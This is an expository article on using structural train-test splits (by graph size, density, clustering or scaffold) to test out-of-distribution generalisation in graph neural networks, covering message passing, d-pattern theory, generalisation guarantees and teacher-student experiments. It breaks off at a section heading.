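# Structural train-test splits as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation in graph neural networks

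## Graph neural networks and splitting data by structure

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input and predicts something about it. A graph is a set of nodes with links between pairs of them, and each node usually carries a list of numbers called its features. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and a citation network as a graph with papers as nodes and references as links. As with other learned models, researchers usually test a GNN by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the part they set aside. A structural split instead divides the data by a rule about the structure of the graphs. For example, researchers might train the model on small graphs and test it on large ones, or train it on nodes in dense neighbourhoods and test it on nodes in sparse ones. The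 fall in accuracy between the training and test groups is some evidence of what the model learned.

Graph problems come at three levels. In node classification, the model labels single nodes, for instance by assigning a subject area to a paper. In link prediction, it scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be linked. In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, for instance by predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The level determines whether a split divides nodes, links or graphs.

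### Message passing and readout

Almost every GNN in use works by message passing, in which each node updates its vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours, once per layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the operation its standard form by rewriting at least eight earlier models as the same two steps, a message step and an update step. One formula can hold both:

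$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^t$ is the vector at node $v$ after $t$ layers, and $h_v^0$ comes from the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the link between $v$ and its neighbour $u$, such as a bond type. The message function $M_t$ turns each neighbour's vector into a message, and the update function $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's old vector. Training adjusts $M_t$ and $U_t$. Both are the same at every node, so a trained GNN will run on a graph of any size or shape, though this does not guarantee that its output will be correct.

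For example, suppose a graph consists of a triangle A-B-C with a tail C-D-E-F, and every node starts with the single feature 1. Each node sends its number to its neighbours as a message, and the update adds the sum of the messages a node receives to its own number. After one layer, A, B, D and E hold 3, C holds 4 and F holds 2. After two layers, A and D both hold 10, although A belongs to a triangle and D does not. No other message and update functions would separate them at this depth, because each has two neighbours, one with two links and one with three. After three layers, A holds 33 and D holds 31, because D's value now reflects that F has only one neighbour. In general, after $T$ layers a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $T$ links of it.

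For a prediction about a node, an ordinary output layer on $h_v^T$ is enough, and for a link the model can compare the vectors at its two ends. A whole graph needs one further step, the readout:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\})$$

The readout function $R$ takes the final vectors of all the nodes in graph $G$ and returns one prediction $\hat{y}$. It has to ignore the order of the nodes, because their numbering is arbitrary. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives the example of a molecule, whose solubility does not depend on the order in which its atoms are listed. This requirement favours sums, means and maxima. A sum, unlike a mean, tends to grow with the number of nodes, which matters when the test graphs are larger than the training graphs.

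In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) separate each layer into a part that determines where information moves and a part that determines what information moves. In the simplest GNNs, the first part is the graph's normalised pattern of links, and training changes only the second. Testing on new graph structures under a structural split therefore changes the computation, even though the learned weights stay the same.

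### What a random split leaves untested

A random split assumes that training and test items are independent draws from one distribution, so the sizes, densities and local shapes that are common in the training set will also be common in the test set. The two sets can even contain the same graphs. Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, searched 54 standard collections for isomorphic graphs, meaning graphs that become identical once one renumbers the nodes. In more than 80% of the collections, at least a tenth of the graphs were isomorphic to another graph in the same collection. Many of these matching graphs have different node labels, so the share falls when the labels must match too. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, it falls from 42% to 19%. A random split can easily put one copy of a duplicated molecule in the training set and another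 in the test set.

Within a single large graph, training and test data overlap in a different way. A randomly chosen test node often has training nodes as neighbours, and the network computes the vectors of two linked nodes from largely the same surrounding nodes.

Structural splits call for two kinds of test data. In-distribution (ID) test data resemble the training data in the splitting property, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data do not. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two for the same trained model:

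$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{accuracy on ID test data} - \text{accuracy on OOD test data}$$

The in-distribution (ID) result has to come from items not used in training. Otherwise, memorisation of the training set would look like a structural effect.

### The recipe

To build a structural split, researchers choose a property, compute it for every item, and divide the items by the result in one of three ways.

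One way to split a graph by structure is to sort its nodes and cut the sorted list. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) give each node $i$ a score $\sigma_i$, sort the nodes in ascending order of score, and treat those with the lowest scores as in-distribution (ID). If the score is minus the node's PageRank, a measure of importance, the most important nodes come first. In their basic setup, the first half of the nodes are ID, and a random draw divides these into training, validation and test sets holding 30%, 10% and 10% of all nodes. The next 10% in the sorted order form an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set, and the last 40%, which have the highest scores, form the OOD test set. The method uses only a dataset's links. Yandex Research's *Structural distributional shifts for graph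 datasets* makes this the main argument for the method, since splitting on node features means screening each new dataset's features and may take expert knowledge. The software library PyTorch Geometric includes this method as a ready-made function.

The second way is to set thresholds. Revolinsky, Shomer and Tang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts*, score each link, for example by how many neighbours its two nodes share. Links below one threshold go to training, links above a second go to the test, and those in between go to validation. They also delete the validation and test links from the training graph, because otherwise the input would contain the links the model has to predict. Unlike sorting, which fixes the size of each part and lets the data determine the scores at the cut, this method fixes the scores and lets the data determine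 the sizes.

When a property has no natural order, such as a molecule's scaffold (its core framework), the way to split the data is to hold out whole groups. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) describes an 80:10:10 split into training, validation and test sets in which no scaffold occurs in more than one set. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of graph datasets with built-in shifts, handles both scaffold and molecule size this way, sorting the graphs into domains and assigning whole domains to each set.

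### Six nodes, split by density

The graph with the triangle and the tail can serve for a complete example. The property is the local clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked:

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the number of links among those neighbours.

| Node | Neighbours | Pairs of neighbours | Linked pairs | Coefficient |
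|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | C, E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | D, F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F has only one neighbour, so the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Sorting the nodes from dense to sparse and cutting the list in half puts A, B and C in the training set and D, E and F in the test set. A full split would also hold back some dense nodes as the ID test set, but six nodes are too few for that. A random draw of three training nodes would produce this division one time in twenty.

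In this example, D, E and F tie, so a cut after the fourth node would have to pick one of them arbitrarily. Nodes in different positions can also share a coefficient of 0, as F does at the end of a chain and D does in the middle of one. In real networks, as Bazhenov and colleagues point out, the low end contains both nodes with a single link and hubs, because the number of links among a hub's neighbours usually grows more slowly than the number of pairs of neighbours. A node classed as "sparse" in a density split is therefore not necessarily peripheral. Bazhenov and colleagues chose the property partly because it depends on triangles, which most standard GNNs cannot count.

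Whether the model may use the test nodes' surroundings during training is a separate decision. In transductive testing, the test nodes belong to the training graph and only their labels are missing. D is a neighbour of C, so D's features enter C's vector at every training step. Inductive testing uses nodes or graphs that are absent from training altogether, so a test on whole held-out graphs is always inductive. In the example, removing D leaves only the triangle for training and raises C's clustering coefficient from 1/3 to 1. Deleting test nodes therefore alters the structure around the training nodes next to the cut. Bahi considers the inductive setting the one that matters for deployment, where new users and molecules keep arriving, and warns that a model can do well transductively by memorising positions in one graph. PyTorch Geometric describes its node split as a tool for transductive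 tasks.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

For an input graph $X$ with label $Y$, Gui and colleagues define covariate shift as a change between training and test data in the distribution of inputs, $P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X)$, with $P(Y|X)$ unchanged. They define concept shift as a change in how the label depends on the input, $P^{\text{train}}(Y|X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(Y|X)$, with $P(X)$ unchanged. For graphs, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) divides covariate shift into feature shift and structure shift, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, count a shift in graph size as a further type. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the narrower term structural covariate shift for training and test data from different regions of one graph.

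Under these definitions, a structural split is pure covariate shift relative to the full input graph, because the rule that assigns items to sets uses the graph and never the labels, so it cannot change how labels depend on the graph. The split can also be concept shift relative to the vectors a GNN computes and uses for prediction, because these can lose part of the input. Suppose the label in the six-node example is "belongs to a triangle". A is in the training set with the label yes, and D is in the test set with the label no. With identical features, any two-layer GNN gives both nodes the same vector, so that vector has different labels in training and test. Zhang and colleagues note that the field applies both terms to a network's internal vectors as well as to its inputs.

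A more realistic case involves homophily, the degree to which linked nodes share a label. If homophily is high in the dense part of a network and low in the sparse part, a neighbour's features are much better evidence about a node's label on the dense side of the split. Bazhenov and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of shift because, they say, practical data nearly always mix them. Gui and colleagues construct a separate split for each kind, but concede that their concept splits unavoidably change $P(X)$ as well.

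### Choices that change the result

The same property can yield quite different tests depending, most obviously, on which end of the scale the model trains on. Training on the triangle and testing on the tail tests whether a model can manage without dense surroundings, while the reverse tests whether it can handle triangles after training without any. *Subgraph Fusion for Generalizing to Out-of-Distribution Links* (2025) describes a link split as "forward" if the property rises from training to test and "backward" if it falls. Bazhenov and colleagues train on the popular end because people tend to label popular items first. The choice is less clear for density, since they find that training nodes lean towards high clustering in some existing benchmark datasets and towards low clustering in others.

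In the sorted design, the OOD validation set lies between the training nodes and the OOD test nodes, so enlarging it widens the gap between them. In the six-node graph, setting C aside would leave only coefficients of 1 in training and 0 in the test. The size of the OOD portion also matters. If it is only the last tenth of the nodes, training covers more of the range, but the test contains only the most extreme cases.

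The last choice is which data to use for selecting the model. Training produces many candidates, one for each setting tried and each intermediate version saved. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes selection on validation data from the training domains, selection by leaving out one training domain at a time, and selection on data from the test domain, which it labels an oracle. It treats the selection rule as part of any method. Gui and colleagues keep both an ID and an OOD validation set and report OOD accuracy under each, while Bazhenov and colleagues assume that no shifted data are available during training. An OOD validation set reveals the direction of the shift, so two accuracy drops are comparable only when the models were selected using the same kind of data.

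### Ordinary training and its alternatives

The baseline in nearly all of this work is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimises the average loss on the training data. The proposed remedies fall mostly into three families:

- Data augmentation adds altered examples to the training set, such as graphs with some links removed or blends of two examples.
- Domain alignment pushes the network to produce similarly distributed vectors for different groups of data.
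- Invariance training rewards predictions that hold equally well across several groups of training data, for instance by penalising differences in loss between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues use "generalisation" only for methods given no data from the test distribution, and "adaptation" for methods given some.

Domain alignment and invariance training need groups, and a structural property does not always supply them. Bazhenov and colleagues divide their continuous scores into ten bins and treat each bin as a domain, and Revolinsky and colleagues bin their training links in a similar way. This approach assumes that differences among the training groups resemble the difference between training and test, which *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) describes as a common assumption in the field. The assumption is demanding under a structural split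 because every training group lies on the same side of the cut. In the six-node graph, one group would be A and B, with coefficient 1, and the other would be C, with coefficient 1/3. The model would have to learn from the difference between these groups what happens when the coefficient is 0.

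## What theory says about unseen local structure

A message-passing GNN works from node features and sums over neighbours, with no direct access to a graph's size or density. A structural split therefore presents it with something new only where the split changes those sums. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) proved in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that when large graphs contain local structure absent from small ones, some networks fit the small training graphs perfectly but fail on the larger ones. Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees of generalisation under different assumptions about how a network combines the vectors of neighbouring nodes and how steeply its output can change.

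### d-patterns

The d-pattern of a node is what a message-passing GNN with $d$ layers can see around it. Yehudai and colleagues define it recursively. The 0-pattern is the node's own feature, which has to come from a finite set. For $d > 0$, the d-pattern consists of the node's own $(d-1)$-pattern and a count of how many neighbours have each $(d-1)$-pattern:

$$p_d(v) = \Big(p_{d-1}(v),\ \{\!\{\,p_{d-1}(u) : u \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big)$$

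The double braces stand for a multiset, a collection that keeps track of repeats but not of order.

Node D in the six-node graph (the triangle A-B-C with the tail C-D-E-F, where every node has the feature 1) gives an example:

- Its 0-pattern is 1, like that of every other node.
- Its 1-pattern is "two neighbours with feature 1". When all features are equal, the 1-pattern is just the degree, the number of neighbours.
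- Its 2-pattern is "degree 2, with one neighbour of degree 3 and one of degree 2", the neighbours being C and E.

Node A has the same 2-pattern as node D but a different 3-pattern, which fits the earlier calculation, where the two nodes had equal values after two layers but not after three.

A node's $d$-pattern doesn't record whether its neighbours are linked to each other, so a split by clustering coefficient can separate nodes with the same pattern. Graph size can also change without changing the patterns. For example, every node in a ring of six has the same $d$-pattern, for every $d$, as every node in a ring of a thousand, so testing on large rings introduces no new local structure for a model trained on small ones.

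### Same pattern, same output

Yehudai and colleagues rely on two results about what a GNN can compute. The first, which restates earlier work, is that a $d$-layer GNN gives the same output for all nodes with the same $d$-pattern. This is because such nodes start from the same vector and receive the same multiset of messages at every layer.

The other result is a kind of converse. For any finite set $P$ of d-patterns from graphs with maximum degree $N$, and any choice of target number for each pattern, some GNN with $d+2$ layers outputs exactly the chosen number on every node with that pattern. The construction gives each pattern its own coordinate, which is 1 for nodes with the pattern and 0 for the rest. Summing the neighbours' vectors then gives the number of neighbours with each pattern, which is the information needed to identify the node's pattern at the next depth. After $d$ rounds,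 two ordinary layers act on each node separately and map its pattern to the target number.

With $|C|$ possible features, the layers need a width of at most

$$\max\{(N+1)^d\,|C|,\ 2\sqrt{|P|}\}$$

For two layers on the six-node graph, this comes to 16. With a maximum degree of 100 and three layers, it exceeds a million. Yehudai and colleagues point out that shallow GNNs are common and that the width stays modest when $d$ is small. But on graphs with large hubs, the network in the proof is much bigger than the ones people usually train.

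### From an unseen pattern to a bad solution

Because the lookup table can hold any values, correct outputs on the training patterns do not constrain the outputs for other patterns. Yehudai and colleagues prove a version of this for whole graphs. Suppose a GNN of depth $d$ solves a task on graphs of every size, and every test graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then there is another GNN, of depth at most $d+3$, that makes no errors on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph.

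The proof modifies the correct network. Write that network as $M(\sum_v H(G)_v)$, where $H$ computes a vector for each node and $M$ is an ordinary network applied to their sum. Replace $H$ with $H'$, which agrees with $H$ on the training patterns and outputs zero on unseen ones. Then add a coordinate that is 1 on unseen patterns and 0 elsewhere. Summed over the graph, this coordinate gives $z(G)$, the number of nodes with unseen patterns. The new network is

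$$F'(G) = M\Big(\sum_v H'(G)_v\Big) + K\,z(G)$$

On a training graph, $z(G) = 0$, so $F'$ gives the same answer as the correct network. Each test graph contains at least one unfamiliar node, which is enough to make $z(G) \geq 1$, so a large enough $K$ makes the error of $F'$ arbitrarily large.

Counting the links in a graph shows the difference between the two networks. A general solution computes each node's degree in one layer, adds up the degrees and halves the total, since each link contributes to two degrees. In the six-node graph the degrees are 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 12 and give the correct answer of 6. If the training graphs have no node of degree above 2, a network that does the same but computes 1,003 instead of 3 for a node of degree 3 makes no training errors, yet it gives 506 for the six-node graph.

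For node tasks the theorem is a matter of degree, and it needs no pattern to be entirely new. Let $P_1(A)$ and $P_2(A)$ be the shares of training nodes and test nodes whose patterns belong to a set $A$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some GNN of depth at most $d+2$ mislabels less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training nodes and a fraction $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ of the test nodes, where

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{A\,:\,P_1(A) < \varepsilon} P_2(A)$$

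A network can be wrong only on patterns that are rare in training and common in the test. If those patterns cover 1% of the training nodes and 40% of the test nodes, such a network is 99% accurate on in-distribution data and 60% accurate on out-of-distribution data, a drop of 39 points.

Random graphs provide a case with almost no overlap. In $G(n,p)$, a graph with $n$ nodes, each pair of nodes is linked independently with probability $p$, so the average degree is about $np$ and doubles when $n$ doubles and $p$ stays fixed. In $G(1000, 0.3)$, degrees cluster around 300 with a standard deviation of about 14, and in $G(2000, 0.3)$ they cluster around 600 with a standard deviation of about 20. Training graphs drawn from the first and test graphs drawn from the second have practically no degrees in common, and therefore practically no d-patterns for any $d > 0$. This separation comes from the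 growth in degree rather than the growth in size alone, since halving $p$ while doubling $n$ would keep the average degree at 300.

### Whether training finds the bad solutions

These theorems prove that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds one. Their existence is weak evidence that it does, because bad solutions also exist under random splits. In $G(1000, 0.3)$, a node's 2-pattern lists the degrees of about 300 neighbours, and two nodes almost never have the same list. A random split of such graphs therefore leaves unseen 2-patterns in every test graph, and the theorem again implies that some network fits the training graphs and fails on the test graphs. Any explanation of why structural splits are harder than random ones has to involve training.

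Yehudai and colleagues have one proof that does. It concerns counting links with the simplest possible GNN, which has one linear layer, the feature 1 on every node and a sum as the readout. Its three weights are $w_1$ for the node itself, $w_2$ for its neighbours and a constant $b$. On a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ links, the output is $n(w_1 + b) + 2m w_2$. This equals $m$ exactly when

$$w_2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{2m}(w_1 + b)$$

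The solution $w_2 = 1/2$ with $w_1 + b = 0$ works for every graph. But if all the training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to links, then for any value of $w_1 + b$ there is a $w_2$ that fits them perfectly. Gradient descent with small steps moves from its random starting point to the nearest of these solutions, and the probability that this is the general solution is zero.

Suppose, for example, that all the training graphs have as many links as nodes, as do the triangle, every ring and the six-node graph. Starting from $w_1 = 0.3$, $w_2 = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, gradient descent ends at a network that outputs $\frac{7}{15}n + \frac{8}{15}m$. This is correct on all the training graphs, whatever their sizes. On ten nodes with all 45 possible links, the network outputs 28.7.

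Two training graphs with different ratios remove the problem, because only the general solution fits both and gradient descent has to reach it. Varying the size alone does not help. Yehudai and colleagues also argue that simple regularisation, which penalises large weights, will not help in general, because the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is never the general one. They note an exception when $2m > n$, where the general solution has the smallest sum of absolute weights, but every connected graph with more than two nodes meets that condition.

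The proof covers one linear layer and one task. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental and comes mainly from tests in which one GNN learns to imitate another.

### Guarantees from a finite training set

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* asks when a small training set is enough. In that paper, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a low training loss guarantees nearly correct outputs on graphs of any size. The argument depends on a distance between inputs, where an input is a graph together with one of its nodes. A function is Lipschitz with constant $B$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Br$. Their general theorem has four conditions:

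- For every radius $r$, a finite set of inputs comes within $r$ of all possible inputs. Such a set is called a cover.
- Every network in the class is Lipschitz, with an upper bound $B_\theta$ on its constant that one can compute from the weights.
- The target function $f^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $B^*$, and networks with $B_\theta \le B^*$ can approximate it as closely as one likes.
- The training set is a cover, and the loss includes a penalty on any excess of $B_\theta$ over $B^*$.

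The proof compares an arbitrary input $x$ with the nearest training input $x_i$. If the training set has $s$ items and the total loss is below $\varepsilon'$, the error on any single item is at most $s\varepsilon'$, and so

$$|f_\theta(x) - f^*(x)| \le B_\theta r + s\varepsilon' + B^* r$$

The first term limits how far the network's output can move between $x$ and $x_i$, and the last does the same for the target. All three can be made small, but only with a very fine cover and a very low loss. For $B^* = 2$ and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem sets $r$ at about 0.006. If a cover that fine takes 10,000 items, the loss has to fall below about 0.000003.

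A finite set can come close to graphs of unlimited size because of the way the network combines neighbours. Wittig and colleagues prove that the conditions on the cover and on the networks hold for GNNs that take the mean, maximum or minimum over neighbours, or a sum divided by the number of nodes in the graph. They also assume a fixed number of layers, bounded features and link weights, and no isolated nodes. A mean gives the same result for a node with 300 neighbours, half with feature 0 and half with feature 1, as for a node with one neighbour of each kind. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for the problem of choosing which facilities to open, and its proof also replaces plain sums with sums divided by the number of nodes.

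Plain sums fall outside the theorem because they let a network compute degrees. In complete graphs, where every node is linked to every other, the degree can be any positive integer. Any distance under which degree is Lipschitz must keep these cases apart, so no finite set is close to all of them. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. For example, the one-layer link counter uses plain sums, and two well-chosen graphs are enough to train it.

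For shortest paths, Wittig and colleagues specify the exact training set to use. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds distances from a source by repeatedly updating each node's value to the smallest total of a neighbour's value and the weight of the link to it, keeping the old value if that is smaller. A GNN that takes minima can carry out $K$ rounds of this in $K$ layers. The training set consists of $K+1$ chains. In each chain, either the source's starting value or the weight of one link is large, and the other quantities along the route are zero. Each chain tests whether the network counts that one quantity in full, while a penalty on the absolute values of the network's parameters pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. If the loss is within $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ of its minimum, then on every graph the error in a $K$-round distance $x$ is at most $\varepsilon(x+1)$.

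The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers routes of at most $K$ links, and larger graphs often need longer ones.
- The strength of the penalty has to grow exponentially with $K$. Even for $K = 2$ and the simplest internal networks, the formula requires a value of about 88,000.
- The source needs a mark. In two triangles joined by a heavy link, Wittig and colleagues find two nodes at distances 2 and 7 from the source that an ordinary GNN cannot tell apart without one.

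The theorems also assume a low regularised loss. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches it, but they test this in experiments on shortest paths.

### How far a fixed model's output moves

*On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes size generalisation from size transferability, which compares the outputs of one fixed model on graphs of different sizes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, ask which properties of two sets of graphs determine how much a fixed model's output changes between them.

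Their main tool is the graphon, a function $W(x,y)$ on the unit square that acts as a recipe for graphs of any size. To make a graph with $n$ nodes, one draws $n$ random positions between 0 and 1 and gives the link between nodes at $x$ and $y$ the weight $W(x,y)$. The nodes have no other features, so the model receives positional encodings, numbers computed from the eigenvectors of the matrix of links. For a message-passing network and two graphs from graphons $W_1$ and $W_2$, the result is

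$$\|f(G_1) - f(G_2)\| \le L_\theta\,(1 + C_{\text{PE}})\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{gra}} + \varepsilon_2)$$

$L_\theta$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and $C_{\text{PE}}$ measures how sensitive the encodings are to changes in the graph. $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the distances between each graph and its graphon. They shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 128 to 2,048 nodes cuts them to about a quarter. $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}$ is the mismatch between the graphons themselves, which larger graphs do not reduce. The bound limits how much the model's output changes between the two graphs. It does not limit the model's error, because a stable model can still be wrong, and its output should change where the right answer differs between the graphs.

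Zhu and colleagues test what this means for the mix of graph sizes in training. They generate graphs from eight graphons and train a model to identify which graphon each graph came from. The training set has a fixed total of 100,000 nodes, split among graphs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 nodes, and a parameter $\lambda$ shifts more of the total to the larger graphs. The test set has equal numbers of graphs at each of these sizes and at 2,048 nodes, a size absent from training.

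As $\lambda$ rises, the encodings in the training set become more like those in the test set, and training error stays near zero. Yet test error falls and then rises. Error on the 2,048-node graphs quickly drops to nearly zero, but error on the familiar sizes climbs until it makes up most of the total. This happens both with a message-passing network and with a model that only pools the encodings. Zhu and colleagues attribute this rise to poor coverage of small graphs. The number of graphs may also matter, since 100,000 nodes make about 780 graphs of 128 nodes but only about 98 of 1,024. The accuracy drop is misleading here. At high $\lambda$ it is negative because the model does better on the unseen size than on the sizes it trained on, even though its overall accuracy is getting worse.

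They also try adding a few synthetic graphs, generated from graphons estimated for each class and on average twice as large as the originals. Adding 1% more graphs reduces error most when the training sizes are badly skewed in either direction. Results are mixed on three real collections with their usual splits. In COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks, error falls from 43.8% to 40.7% with 1% added but rises to 47.5% with 5%.

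Changing the graphon increases error more. Zhu and colleagues take a model with under 5% test error and replace half of the test graphs with graphs from altered graphons. Error rises sharply on the altered half at the first step but barely changes on the original half.

### Why the results do not conflict

The random graphs $G(n,p)$ and $G(2n,p)$ are a hard case in Yehudai and colleagues' analysis but an easy one in Zhu and colleagues'. In the latter, the mismatch term is zero because both graphs correspond to the same graphon, the constant function $W = p$. Drawing links at random, instead of using $p$ as a weight, adds noise that also fades as the graphs grow. Halving $p$ in the larger graph keeps the degrees constant and so removes the difficulty for plain sums, but it creates a mismatch in Zhu and colleagues' analysis because the graphon changes from $p$ to $p/2$. The analyses differ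 because Zhu and colleagues divide the matrix of links by the number of nodes, so their networks respond to the fraction of nodes that are neighbours, while a plain sum responds to the number of neighbours. Which size split is harder therefore depends on the network as well as on the graphs.

Division discards the information needed to count links, so the guarantees apply to tasks whose answers can be computed without absolute numbers. One of Wittig and colleagues' examples is a version of PageRank that averages over neighbours. After $K$ rounds, its error is at most $\xi^K$ on a graph of any size, where $\xi$ is the damping factor. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 layers bring the error below 0.01.

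The positive results also assume a limit on how steeply the output can change. The bad link counter outputs 2 for a node of degree 2 and 1,003 for a node of degree 3, and the penalty on $B_\theta$ is meant to exclude such jumps. Without them, a test pattern need not have occurred in training if it is close to one that did. Yehudai and colleagues place no limit on the weights, so in their theorems a near match helps no more than a complete mismatch.

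Wittig and colleagues assume a training set that comes close to every possible input. For tasks other than shortest paths, they prove only that such a set exists. A structural split tends to work against this assumption because it removes a whole region of inputs from training. Splits by size are a partial exception, since a small graph can lie very close to a large one under mean or minimum aggregation.

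Real graphs fit neither theory well. Zhu and colleagues' results are for dense graphs, in which the typical degree grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Molecules and most social networks are sparse, so dividing by $n$ pushes their links towards zero as the graphs grow. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) replaces graphons with graphops, more general limits that can also describe sparse graphs.

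When a graph neural network aggregates by plain sums, its ability to generalise to larger graphs depends on whether node degrees stay bounded. If all features are equal and no node has more than four neighbours, only 70 different 2-patterns are possible, and a modest set of small graphs could contain them all. With up to ten neighbours, the number is 184,756. Atoms in organic molecules rarely have more than four bonds, although the different elements multiply the number of possible patterns. In a standard model of social networks, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, the largest degree grows with the network. On this theory, a split by size should therefore reduce accuracy less on molecules than on social networks.

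## Experiments on generated graphs

Splitting real data by one structural property usually changes other properties too. Larger social networks, for example, tend to have larger hubs. With generated graphs, researchers can vary size, density and the spread of degrees separately, and compute every label by the same rule in training and test. They can also choose a rule that the network is able to express, so a failure on the test graphs cannot be due to limited expressive power. Such experiments can show whether training leads to the bad solutions that the d-pattern theorems describe.

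### Students that imitate a teacher

Yehudai and colleagues ran the first clear test of this kind in 2021. They gave a "teacher" GNN random weights between -0.1 and 0.1, froze it, and used its output on each graph as the label. They trained a "student" GNN to reproduce these outputs. The student had the same design but used vectors of length 64 instead of 32, so some setting of its weights matches the teacher on graphs of every size. Both networks used one to three layers to add up neighbours' vectors, then passed the sum over all nodes through two ordinary layers.

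The training graphs came from $G(n,p)$, with 40 to 50 nodes and a link probability of 0.3, which gives an average degree of about 12 to 15. On new graphs of the same kind, the students' error was effectively zero. The tests on other graphs went as follows:

- With $p$ fixed at 0.3, error grew as the test graphs went from 50 to 150 nodes. For three-layer networks, it kept growing up to 500 nodes.
- When $p$ fell as $n$ rose, so that the average degree stayed constant, error at the same sizes was far lower.
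- With test graphs of 150 nodes and $p = 0.3$, error fell as the training set took in larger graphs.
- With test graphs of 100 nodes and $p$ anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, error was lowest at $p = 0.15$.

In the last result, the test graphs with $p = 0.15$ have about the same average degree as the training graphs, roughly 15, and therefore a similar mix of d-patterns. Size cannot explain the result, because every test graph has 100 nodes, and neither can link probability, because the students did worse at the training value of 0.3 than at 0.15. Clustering does differ from training, since the local clustering coefficient in $G(n,p)$ averages $p$ and so falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The students still performed well, as one would expect of networks that cannot detect whether a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

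The two link probabilities differ greatly. The table gives average losses at 100 nodes for three-layer versions of the GNN described above and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common architecture that also adds up neighbours but passes each sum through a small network of its own. Yehudai and colleagues divide each loss by the typical size of the quantity in question.

| Task | GNN, $p=0.3$ | GNN, $p=0.15$ | GIN, $p=0.3$ | GIN, $p=0.15$ |
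|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a teacher on each node | 3,500 | 0.02 | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Predict each node's degree | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |
| Imitate a teacher on the whole graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |
| Count the links | 1,800,000 | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |

The results at $p = 0.3$ vary widely between runs. The GNN that imitates a teacher on each node has a mean of 3,500 over ten runs and a standard deviation of 9,240, so one or two very bad runs must account for most of the mean. How badly a student fails seems to depend heavily on the random draw.

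Performance on link counting stays poor even when the degrees match. A likely reason is the readout, which now sums over about twice as many nodes as in training, so the final layers receive totals they were not trained on. The d-patterns of single nodes do not capture this difference. The readout cannot be the full explanation, though, because the students that imitate a teacher on whole graphs use the same kind of readout and do well.

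In a separate set of runs, adding one labelled graph with 100 nodes and $p = 0.3$ to the training set reduced the GNN's loss on whole-graph imitation from about 30,000 to 53 and its loss on degree prediction from 363 to 0.27. The same networks could therefore do much better on the larger graphs, but the small graphs alone had put too few constraints on what they learned.

Models also fail to generalise from larger graphs to smaller ones. Yehudai and colleagues trained student networks on larger graphs with $p = 0.3$ and tested them on graphs of 50 nodes. On a logarithmic scale, the loss was 1.87 after training on 90 to 100 nodes, 3.1 after 140 to 150, and 4.36 after 190 to 200. We would not expect this if large graphs were just harder.

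### Where matching the average degree is not enough

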